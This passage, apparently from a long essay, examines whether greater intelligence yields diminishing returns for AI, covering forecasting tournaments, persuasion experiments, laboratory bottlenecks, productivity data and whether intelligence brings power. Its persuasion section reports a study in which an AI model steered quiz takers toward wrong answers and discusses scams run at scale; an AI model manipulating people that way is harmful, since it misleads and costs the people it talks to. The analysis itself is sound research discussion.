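The prediction about geopolitical forecasting is harder to test, because each event happens once and the questions differ every time. The forecasting site Metaculus runs regular tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions. Metaculus chooses the bots by their results on other questions, so that lucky ones don't get in on the questions that count. On a yes-or-no question that turns out "yes", the bots' score is

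$$100 \times \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{bots' probability}}{\text{professionals' probability}}\right)$$

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The averages in the table come from *FutureEval Spring Results* and from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column uses each average to estimate how much less probability the bots typically gave to the actual outcome than the professionals did.

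| Tournament | Bots' average score | Shortfall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The spring tournament ran from January to April and compared the teams on 99 questions on subjects including politics, business and science. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Neither 2026 result is statistically significant. In the summer tournament, two equally good teams would have finished at least that far apart about 94 per cent of the time. The best individual forecasters were still people. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer,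 and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

This is what we would expect if people were at the limit and AI had just reached it. The bots gained almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and then only one more. But AI that was about to overtake people would produce the same result when it drew level, and one season is too short to distinguish between the two possibilities. With 99 questions, the margin of error was about 3.6 points either way. Narrowing it to one point would take about 1,300 questions, assuming they varied as much as those in the spring.

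### The dispute over ForecastBench

The other main comparison, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, had estimated in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that AI would draw level around November 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The best system came from the company Cassi AI.

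This result is stronger for the questions that ForecastBench generates automatically from data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. AI matched the superforecasters on these in May, and 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard by July. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks many of these systems probably are better on such questions, where looking up a lot of data helps. The remaining questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and more often require judgment about one-off events. On these, Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters, but the margin was too small to count as a win.

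Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems had been compared with an old human result. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, on different questions, and the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same problem among its caveats and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

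A more basic problem is that the AI systems see the market's current price when they forecast on market questions, so a system can score well by repeating it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 had done worse than the price they were given, and none had demonstrably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. An earlier preprint from Vaticinus Research, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), found that AI models added almost no information to the price and had not improved at this in two years, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much. If that is right, equal scores on market questions may hide a human advantage. But the comparison with superforecasters rests on a single round of human forecasts, and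 the Metaculus results, which don't depend on that round, also show AI close to the professionals.

Earlier claims of parity were even weaker. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that its system matched the superforecasters, but tested it on questions whose answers were already known, so a search could return an article written after the event. Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that the researchers found such leaks in 1.65 per cent of search results, and concludes that no claim up to that point had ruled out leaks or chance.

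Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use elections as an example. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared superforecasters' forecasts for 16 races with those of the prediction market Polymarket, as they stood the day before the November vote. The superforecasters had the better Brier score, 0.086 against 0.101, assuming the Democrat won in Alaska, where votes were still being counted. The gap would be wider if she lost. In Iowa the superforecasters gave the eventual winner a 52 per cent chance, while Polymarket gave 43 per cent. The market price was therefore probably not the best possible forecast, but surprises on one election night tend to go in the same direction, so the 16 races amount to fewer than 16 independent tests. The comparison did not include any AI.

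Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully surpass trained people at forecasting. As of December 2026, AI has caught up with trained people, sooner than many forecasters expected, but has not meaningfully surpassed them, at least on political events. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and changed his mind within a year. The LessWrong essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that events have falsified the prediction or soon will, but AI matching trained people does not contradict it.

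### How much room is left above the best forecasters

The forecaster Daniel Reeves expects AI to level off at or slightly above the best people. Astral Codex Ten describes his evidence, a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent on sports and 6 per cent on box-office takings. If thousands of people betting money can barely beat a formula, perhaps the formula is close to the best possible forecast.

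Alexander replies that sport is a special case because leagues work hard to make it unpredictable. They cap salaries and share out new players to keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch a contest that the tallest player always won. In the sports data, the markets' Brier scores were 0.04 points better than the score from guessing 50 per cent every time. On Metaculus, where many questions are geopolitical, professionals' scores are 0.13 points better. Forecasters can therefore predict at least three times as much in politics as in sport.

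He then roughly guesses the best possible performance by assuming that AI's gain over the best people will match an earlier one, such as that of prediction markets over simple models or of chess programs over grandmasters. By his guesses, if a good prediction market gives a 50 per cent chance to events that do happen, the best possible AI would give them 54 to 62 per cent on average.

Four points sounds like very little, but the average hides larger differences. Suppose the AI's probabilities are accurate, and that on questions where the market says 50, it says 64 half the time and 36 the other half. More of the events that happen will be ones it rated at 64, so its average for those events is

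$$0.64 \times 0.64 + 0.36 \times 0.36 \approx 0.54$$

An AI at the bottom of Alexander's range would therefore disagree with the market by about 14 points on a typical question. Someone who bought a contract at 50 when it was worth 64 would expect a profit of 28 per cent. An AI at the top of his range would typically disagree with the market by about 25 points.

Whether this would be "meaningfully" better depends partly on how the word is defined. Narayanan and Kapoor admit they aren't sure how much allowance to make for minor human failings, such as giving probabilities that are systematically too high or too low. An AI that did better only by avoiding those failings might not count against their claim, but a lead as large as the one Alexander guesses surely should. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70 per cent.

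### Steering without predicting

An agent can often bring about an outcome that it could not have predicted. A cyclist can't predict how far the handlebars will be turned in ten minutes, but still gets home, because each wobble needs only a small correction. In the earlier example, an error of one kilometre that doubled every two days grew to 1,000 kilometres in 20 days. If someone measures the error every day and pushes it back to one kilometre, it never exceeds about 1.4 kilometres. This requires one-day forecasts, which are easy even in that chaotic system, and enough power to make the correction.

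Nothing prevents an AI from dealing with problems as they arise, as a factory manager does when termites appear. Heylighen overlooks this when he argues that an AI could never remove every obstacle to making paperclips. He lists termites, rust, floods, lightning and burrowing rodents, adds that each remedy creates new problems, and concludes that the planning would never end. That is true of an agent that has to plan for everything in advance, but Heylighen himself describes how living things survive by responding to disturbances as they come.

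More intelligence can help control an unpredictable system even if it barely extends the forecast. A better controller notices a problem sooner and picks a correction with fewer side effects. If AI can learn the "cloud laws" that Noahpinion describes, it might steer even plasma or turbulent air. Steering requires frequent measurements and a chance to act before the damage is done, so it helps a campaign that can change its message after each week's polls, but would not have helped anyone who had to make a single decision about whether to start a war.

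### Persuasion

Persuasion is a way of steering people, and irreducible error does not easily explain a limit on it. Someone who refuses to hand over their savings to a stranger is not refusing at random. If human persuaders are near the limit, it must be because most listeners will not give up what matters to them whatever anyone says, and that prediction needs its own evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor rightly insist that tests of persuasion should measure whether people act against their own interest. They criticise an evaluation of dangerous capabilities in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others could give a £20 bonus to charity, but people often donate without any pressure. Such results don't show whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

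The largest study of AI persuasion has the same gap. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and most then discussed it with a model. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model moved opinions by only about 1.6 points more. Training a model specifically to persuade made more difference, raising the effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions raised it by up to 27 per cent. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

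At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, gaining another ten points from scale alone would take more than a million times as much. That fits the view that making models larger soon stops helping much, although the gains from training show that the models were not at a limit. Either way, the study does not test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because participants give up nothing by changing a number on a survey.

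*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,242 people took an online quiz that paid for correct answers. A persuader, either a person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to talk the quiz takers into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. When steering them towards wrong answers, the model lowered their accuracy by about 15 percentage points, while human persuaders, who earned a bonus for succeeding, lowered it by about 8. The quiz takers earned less as a result, so in a sense the AI got them to act against their interest, and did so more effectively than people did.

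But they did not know that they were acting against it. They wanted the right answer and trusted bad advice, with little at stake. The human persuaders were ordinary participants, not trained salespeople or con artists. The result is evidence against a general human advantage in persuasion, but weaker evidence about whether an AI could get someone to empty a bank account or betray an employer. Researchers can't ethically test that with realistic stakes.

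An AI could also do great harm without being more persuasive than a skilled person. If a scam works on one listener in 1,000, a fraudster who holds 20 conversations a day will find a victim about every seven weeks. An AI system with the same success rate that held a million conversations a day would find 1,000 victims daily.

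## The limits set by experiments and physical resources

A brilliant plan achieves little without the machines, materials and time to carry it out. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explained this in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, using the economic idea of marginal returns. The marginal return to land or labour is how much more a business produces when it adds a little of that input and keeps the others the same. An air force with no spare planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei suggested thinking about intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task and how soon.

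He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Five things would still hold it back:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and each experiment may depend on the result of the one before.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
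- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Human institutions get in the way. Laws, habits and governments are slow to change, and an AI with good values would not simply override them.
- Physical laws set limits that nothing can break, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy it takes to erase a bit.

Amodei treats only physical laws as absolute limits. The other four limits may be just as firm in the short run, but he expects intelligence to find ways around them over the years. Biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now need live animals to learn, and physicists might build a bigger accelerator sooner. Kelly's argument that smarter physicists would learn nothing without a collider is therefore strongest for the period before they build the next one.

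Amodei's main example is biology, a field he used to work in. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks such discoveries could come ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. If these discoveries drove half of progress and the rest continued at its old pace, biology would advance about 5.5 times as fast.

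His evidence is that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck, and that many discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This is a good example of a missing idea holding up progress, although the idea looks more obvious in hindsight, because biologists in the 1980s knew of many other curiosities in bacteria and most of those did not lead to a revolution.

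*Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes a footnote in which Amodei says that AI will probably improve itself, but with less effect than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will eventually limit what it can do. A reader there asks how anyone could be confident that these bottlenecks can't be avoided. Nobody could be, but a single unavoidable bottleneck is enough to limit progress toward a goal. For example, a new drug that reaches the last stage of testing in a week still has to wait for the patients in the trial.

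### Intelligence saturation

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, the AI researcher Kording and the economist Marinescu (2025) turned the idea into a model of the whole economy. They call anything that changes the physical world an effector, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. A more intelligent operator wastes less of the excavator's capacity, but more intelligence doesn't help once the excavator is working at its physical limit. They think cooking is similar, since nobody knows of a recipe that makes food dramatically more enjoyable.

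In their model, the economy's output $Y$ depends on a physical input $P$ (machines and hands-on work) and an intelligence input $I$ (AI and work that people can do at a screen):

$$Y = \left[\tau P^{\rho} + (1-\tau) I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

The weight $\tau$ measures how important the physical input is, and the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When $\sigma$ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, like planes and pilots, and adding more of one without the other soon stops helping.

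Suppose the weights are equal and $\sigma$ is 0.5, so that $\rho$ is −1. The formula then simplifies to

$$Y = \frac{2PI}{P+I}$$

With the physical input fixed at 1, raising intelligence from 1 to 10 lifts output from 1 to about 1.8, and no amount of intelligence lifts it above 2. The result changes a great deal if the inputs can replace each other more easily:

| Intelligence | Output when $\sigma = 0.5$ | Output when $\sigma = 0.9$ | Output when $\sigma = 1$ |
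|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1.9998 | 32 | 100 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 512 | Unlimited |

At an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of $PI$ and has no ceiling. Returns still diminish, since with $P$ fixed, ten times the output takes a hundred times the intelligence. At 0.9 there is a ceiling, but it is so high that it would hardly matter for a long time.

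So the case for saturation depends on the value of $\sigma$, and Kording and Marinescu say that no one has measured it directly. They use 0.6, a figure for how easily machines and workers replace each other in American manufacturing, on the grounds that machines are rather like the physical input and workers rather like the intelligence input. They set $\tau$ at 0.2, which they chose to illustrate one possible path for wages. If both inputs start at 1, the ceiling is

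$$Y_{\max} = \tau^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

With their own values, the ceiling is about 11 times present output. When they vary the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.9, the ceiling ranges from 5 times present output to about two million times. The model shows clearly how returns could run out, but it is almost no help in predicting whether they run out soon after the human level.

Saturation also wouldn't necessarily stop people from paying for more intelligence. In the first column of the table, a little extra intelligence adds about 30 times less to output at a level of 10 than at a level of 1. Kording and Marinescu report that the price of a given AI task halves roughly every six months. At that rate, the price falls by a factor of 30 in about two and a half years. A little extra intelligence at a level of 10 would then add as much output per dollar as it did at a level of 1 before the price fell.

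### Building more machines

The ceiling in the worked example also rises if the physical input does. Suppose intelligence is practically unlimited, so that output is $2P$, and that a unit of output can become a unit of machinery. If a tenth of output goes into new machines, and 5 per cent of the old ones wear out each year, $P$ grows by 15 per cent a year. Output then doubles about every five years, with no upper limit in the model. Physical inputs limit output at any given moment, but in the long run they limit only how fast it grows.

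The physical input, though, includes people who cook, build and care for patients as well as machines, and Kording and Marinescu assume that machines replace these people poorly. If so, adding machines without adding workers leads to another ceiling. Whether that ceiling holds depends largely on robots. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving every 13 years, and the decline has been slowing. This is extremely slow compared with progress in AI, and it supports their view for the near future. It is weaker evidence about what robots will cost once much more capable AI designs and controls them.

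Inventions can raise the ceiling too. In the model, intelligence is one more quantity to add, so there is no difference between a thousand ordinary engineers and one who thinks of a better machine. In the first column, an invention that doubled what every machine and worker could do would raise the ceiling from 2 to 4. Kording and Marinescu leave technological change in physical production to future research. Their argument holds for existing tools, but this is a large omission because designing new tools is one of the main uses of intelligence.

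### A simulation of slow experiments

New tools need testing, which can take months however clever the inventor is. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, simulated this problem for *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026).

Each simulated agent faces 100 hypotheses that might lead to progress, in most settings mixed with hundreds of others that never do. It tests one at a time. If the result is an improvement, the agent keeps it, and this may open up further hypotheses that it couldn't test before. An agent's intelligence is a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. With probability $\beta$ it picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a fraction $r$ of the available hypotheses are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is $\beta + (1-\beta)r$, which is the same as $r + (1-r)\beta$.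 The more intelligent of two agents therefore finds the next productive hypothesis faster by a factor of

$$M = \frac{r + (1-r)\,\beta_{\text{high}}}{r + (1-r)\,\beta_{\text{low}}}$$

Luuk gives a "regular" agent a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a superintelligent one 0.9. If half of the hypotheses are productive, the speedup $M$ is only 1.7, because even random guesses often succeed. If one in 20 is productive, $M$ is 6.2. As productive hypotheses become rarer still, $M$ approaches but never exceeds 9, the ratio of the two agents' intelligence (0.9 divided by 0.1).

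Luuk ran each setting 100 times and measured how long the agents took to make every discovery they could. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital settings and 100 in the physical ones. In some runs, ten important hypotheses needed official approval, which made testing them take 20 times as long in the digital settings and 5 times as long in the physical ones.

| Setting | Regular agent's time | Superintelligent agent's time | Speedup |
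|---|---|---|---|
| Most facts known, no useless hypotheses added | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Most facts known, many useless hypotheses | 98 | 13 | 7.5 |
| Digital, few facts known | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, few facts known | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

In the first two rows, adding useless hypotheses raises the speedup from 1.8 to 7.5 because the regular agent gets slower, not because the superintelligent agent gets faster. Luuk concludes that people who expect AI to transform the physical world within days need problems that are hard enough for intelligence to matter but quick enough to test that the whole search is short. He argues that these conditions rarely occur together, but accepts that they can in purely digital work, such as finding flaws in software.

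Approvals make the superintelligent agent take nearly five times as long and the regular agent only 1.6 times as long, because an agent that wastes little time on bad ideas spends a larger share of its time waiting for permission. The superintelligent agent still finishes well ahead of the regular one. This is a numerical example of Amodei's point about institutions.

The gap between the digital and physical settings is the largest in the table. Even an agent that always picks the best hypothesis takes about 95 times as long in the physical setting, mostly because Luuk assumed that a physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one. The regular agent with fast tests finishes about 11 times sooner than the superintelligent agent with slow ones, so in this simulation, speeding up the tests saves more time than getting better at choosing them.

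The range of 1.8 to 8.9 also follows largely from the choice to give the regular agent a $\beta$ of 0.1. Nobody has measured how often scientists pick the best available hypothesis. When Luuk compared the superintelligent agent with one that picks the best hypothesis 0.9 per cent of the time, the speedup reached 55.

### Designing better experiments

In Luuk's simulation, agents can use their intelligence only to choose from a given list. Real scientists also invent quicker ways to test ideas. The superintelligent agent in the physical setting runs about ten tests, which take 979 units of time. Suppose it first spends 200 units developing and checking a method that cuts each test from 100 units to 10. The ten tests then take about 98 units, for a total of 298. That is 29 times as fast as the regular agent, far above the supposed limit of 9 times.

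Luuk replies that a new method is a hypothesis that also needs testing, so the example includes 200 units for that. He admits that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that the simulation leaves this out. He calls the fixed testing time the simulation's strongest assumption.

The simulation also assumes that each test settles one hypothesis. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, that a test takes a week, and that a laboratory has ten dishes. Testing ten compounds a week, one to a dish, finds the right one after about 50 weeks on average. A cleverer researcher puts each compound into a different combination of dishes. Ten dishes allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, so the pattern of dishes in which the bacteria die identifies the compound after a single week. (This works only if the compounds don't interfere with one another.)

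The researcher doesn't need any idea which compound is likely to work, so by Luuk's measure they might have no intelligence. Yet the design reduces the number of tests by a factor that grows with the number of compounds, since 20 dishes are enough for a million. Luuk argues that more informative experiments would reduce the number only by a constant factor. The design can't shorten the week that the bacteria take to respond. It also doesn't help when each discovery has to come before the next, as when a chemist can't test a drug until someone has found the protein it should act on.

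### How much a falling apple reveals

Each dish gives the answer to one yes-or-no question, and the design works because each answer rules out half of the remaining compounds. No single bit of data can be expected to rule out more. Yudkowsky thinks people fall far short of this limit, and illustrates the point with a story, *That Alien Message*.

In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140 on today's scale, and the stars start to flicker at a rate of one bit per second. Over six weeks they transmit about four million bits, which form a picture of another universe. The next picture arrives ten years later. By the third picture, physicists have worked out much of that universe's physics, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. Very little time has passed for the aliens sending the pictures, who think far more slowly than the humans do.

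Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as the leading one. If he is right, a much better reasoner would need far fewer experiments than people do, and laboratory bottlenecks would matter much less.

The computational physicist who blogs as titotal argues that the webcam example is wrong or at least misleading. Under Newton's law, masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move toward each other. A gentle breeze exerts billions of times more force on an apple than the gravity of another apple half a metre away. To explain the fall by gravity, the AI would have to suppose that something off-screen is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. A simpler guess would be that the camera is in an accelerating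 spaceship, or that things just fall. More frames soon stop helping, because the 2,001st shows nearly the same thing as the first 2,000.

Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out the wind to measure the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's took centuries of observations of Mercury, as well as photographs of starlight passing near the Sun during an eclipse. titotal also reveals that the article's pictures of an apple and grass were generated by software that contains neither theory of gravity, so an AI that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they came from.

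The two writers are partly addressing different questions. Yudkowsky says only that the AI would have the hypothesis in mind, while titotal mostly shows that it couldn't know the hypothesis was true. Even Yudkowsky's story fits titotal's point. In it, two rival theories survive years of study of the first picture, the second picture rules one of them out, and the third forces a major change to the other. His brilliant physicists need very few observations, but they have to wait ten years for each.

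Having the right hypothesis early is still very useful, because researchers then know which experiment to do next. Astronomers had little reason to measure starlight near an eclipsed Sun so precisely before Einstein's theory. But even with a better theory, they had to wait for the next eclipse. Luuk gives the example of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 but could not detect until 2012, when they had a powerful enough accelerator.

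titotal grants that no real AI would have as little to go on as two pictures. An actual system starts with most of what scientists have published, and the hurricane forecasts suggest that existing data can hold a good deal that experts have missed. So the number of new experiments a superintelligence would need probably varies enormously between fields. It might be small where good records already exist, as with the weather. It would be larger where the crucial measurement needs an instrument that nobody has built, or where the question is how a new drug affects people after ten years.

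### The backlog of untested ideas

If AI makes ideas easy to produce while tests stay slow, testing becomes the bottleneck and untested ideas pile up. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to check all the ideas that AI is about to generate.

A growing backlog of untested hypotheses would be weak evidence that extra intelligence was going to waste, although Amodei and Luuk would predict one. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a year. Its staff used to think of 20 a year, one of which was right. With AI they think of 200, ten of which are right. If they test 20 of these at random, they still make about one discovery a year. If the AI can choose 20 of which half are right, they make ten. The backlog grows by 180 hypotheses a year in both cases, so its size doesn't show whether science is ten times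 as productive as before or no more productive.

Progress depends on how well scientists and their AI choose which experiments to run. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that they should weigh how plausible an idea is, how much the test costs and how much uncertainty the result would remove. It notes that AI agents in Google's Co-Scientist debated and ranked ideas in biomedicine, but experts still decided which ones to test in the laboratory. According to *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026), AI can also compare past results with new hypotheses on a scale that no researcher could match, and so improve the design of the next experiment even where physical tests limit the speed of research.

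A backlog can be a delay or a lasting limit, depending on its cause. Some would shrink if laboratories bought more equipment or automated their work, but others depend on how fast mice age. When waiting is expensive, people also have a reason to look for quicker tests, a kind of problem that Luuk's simulation leaves out.

### AI in the productivity figures

If AI were already relieving a major shortage of intelligence, one might expect the economy to be growing much faster. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, mostly because the country imports so much of the equipment. Including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom raises the estimate to about 0.6 per cent.

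These figures measure the effect of spending on AI and of investors feeling richer. Furman left out any gains to the people who use AI. He thinks such gains have begun, but calls the signs of them "debatable and not large".

Other data support this. The San Francisco Federal Reserve publishes a measure of productivity that adjusts for how hard existing workers and equipment are being used. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that this measure rose by 0.07 per cent in the year to early 2026, while ordinary output per hour rose by about 2.5 per cent. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also find that AI's effect on productivity has been small, and think the recent pickup probably has older causes. The expert quoted in Ma (2026), *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff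 has begun*, is more optimistic and says the economy is entering a "harvest phase" after years of investment.

Kording and Marinescu treat small gains as evidence of saturation. They cite a Danish study in which workers who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their time, and an American survey from late 2024 that put the saving at 5.4 per cent for users and 1.4 per cent for the whole workforce. But those chatbots were far weaker than today's systems, and the workforce figure is low partly because many people weren't using AI at all. Small gains from light use of weak AI are therefore poor evidence of how much people would gain from using strong AI heavily.

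Carollo and colleagues report that most American firms still use AI little or not at all. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) write in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that a technology of this kind usually gets better and cheaper first, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and only after that do the national statistics show a gain. A firm's productivity may even fall before it rises, a pattern economists call a J-curve. In a July interview that Feng (2026) reports in *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?*, Furman divided firms into three groups. Some are losing productivity because they have hired people to work out how to use AI and haven't yet succeeded. Most have not adopted it on a large scale. Perhaps 10 per cent have learned to use it well and are gaining a lot.

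Furman does not expect an explosion even after this apparent delay. His best guess is that growth in output per hour will rise from about 1.5 per cent a year to about 2.5 per cent, and he rejects the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Over 30 years, growth of 1.5 per cent raises output per hour by 56 per cent, 2.5 per cent roughly doubles it, and 10 per cent multiplies it by 17. His guess is compatible with strong bottlenecks, but it is not evidence for them because it is only a forecast.

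Kording and Marinescu's model offers a better test. If physical inputs were already the main bottleneck, automation should be pushing workers from screen-based jobs into hands-on ones. They cite estimates from early 2025 that imply the share of workers in hands-on jobs has barely changed or even fallen, because firms that don't use AI have been growing more slowly. At least up to that point, these estimates fit a delay better than a limit. One physical shortage has since affected the supply of AI itself. Carollo and colleagues report that the data centre boom has driven up the price of memory chips.

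## What intelligence has bought people and groups

Nobody has seen a superintelligent AI try to gain power, but there is plenty of evidence about what intelligence does for people. Some writers conclude from this evidence that AI would gain little power by becoming more intelligent, because the most powerful people are rarely the most brilliant.

### Authority and trust

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had more or less defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

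Separating intelligence from authority avoids this result, and Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government he leads legitimate. Games like Go and Diplomacy give the wrong idea about power because their designers meant them to reward strategic reasoning. Patel accepts that an AI could have a politician's skills and drives, but he doesn't think training AI to write code does much to produce them.

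A president's authority doesn't depend on day-to-day cleverness, but winning the office takes skill in choosing allies and deciding when to run. One of Patel's readers asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The reader argued that power also takes charisma, ambition and a tolerance for risk, but that this doesn't make intelligence a weak input.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that greater intelligence helps much with persuading people. They point out that being much cleverer than a dog is little help in talking it out of a bone. This is true, but people rarely need to persuade dogs, because they can train them as puppies, offer them something tastier and hold the lead. AI can also talk to people in their own language, and in the quiz experiment it already misled them more effectively than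 other people did.

### The test scores of leaders

In their main argument, from 2022, Barak and Edelman distinguish work that others can judge on its merits when it is finished, such as a bridge design, from long-term strategy, which nobody can judge with confidence until years later. Because the world is so unpredictable, they expect extra intelligence to help an engineer much more than a chief executive. A company with a human chief executive and AI engineers might therefore do as well as one that AI runs entirely.

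Their evidence comes from a test that the Swedish military gave to young men. Scores run from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5, and two points make one standard deviation. Barak and Edelman took these averages from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues:

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568,000 |
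| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046,000 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675,000 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leading a company or country, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent in intelligence, about three standard deviations above the mean. Even the heads of the largest companies score only 0.85 standard deviations above the mean on average. They also think that firms that pay their chief executives so much would hire cleverer ones if it helped.

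The comparison with doctors is weaker than it looks, because students need excellent grades to get into medical school, while nobody has to pass an exam to become a mayor. The table also contains some evidence against the argument. Barak and Edelman say that strategy covers longer periods or more people, but the chief executives with the most employees have the highest scores. Scientists also make long-term plans. A commenter gives the example of Richard Hamilton, who outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman made it work.

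A larger problem is that modest scores among leaders don't imply diminishing returns. Suppose success depends partly on ability and partly on other things, such as drive, connections and luck. If ability and success both follow bell curves with correlation $\rho$, people who are $s$ standard deviations above average in success have an average ability of

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ability} \mid \text{success} = s] = \rho s$$

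In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer studied 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom ran companies. The median head of a large company earned more than 99.9 per cent of the population, which is 3.09 standard deviations above average on a bell curve. A correlation of 0.3 between ability and success would predict that his ability was 0.93 standard deviations above average, higher than about 82 per cent of the population. The actual figure was 83 per cent. Yet the returns to ability never diminish in this model, since each extra standard deviation of ability adds 0.3 standard deviations of success, however clever someone already is. The most successful people aren't the cleverest because few people are exceptional at everything, and there is more than one way to succeed.

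In the same study, Adams and colleagues looked for diminishing returns among chief executives by dividing the highest scorers into bands of about 1 per cent of the population each. Pay still rose by about the same percentage with each step up in ability, and so by a growing amount in kronor. But the effect was small. Cognitive ability, height and a psychologist's rating of qualities such as initiative and emotional stability together explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in pay.

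Cognitive ability counted for more than height in predicting who would become a chief executive in Sweden, whereas Patel suggests that extreme power may have even less to do with abstract intelligence than with height. The psychologist's rating had a weight of 58 per cent, cognitive ability 31 per cent and height 12 per cent. By these weights, an extra centimetre of height counted as much as about 0.9 IQ points. Height probably doesn't improve strategy, so its weight also makes it harder to infer from hiring what a company needs.

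### Whether ability stops helping

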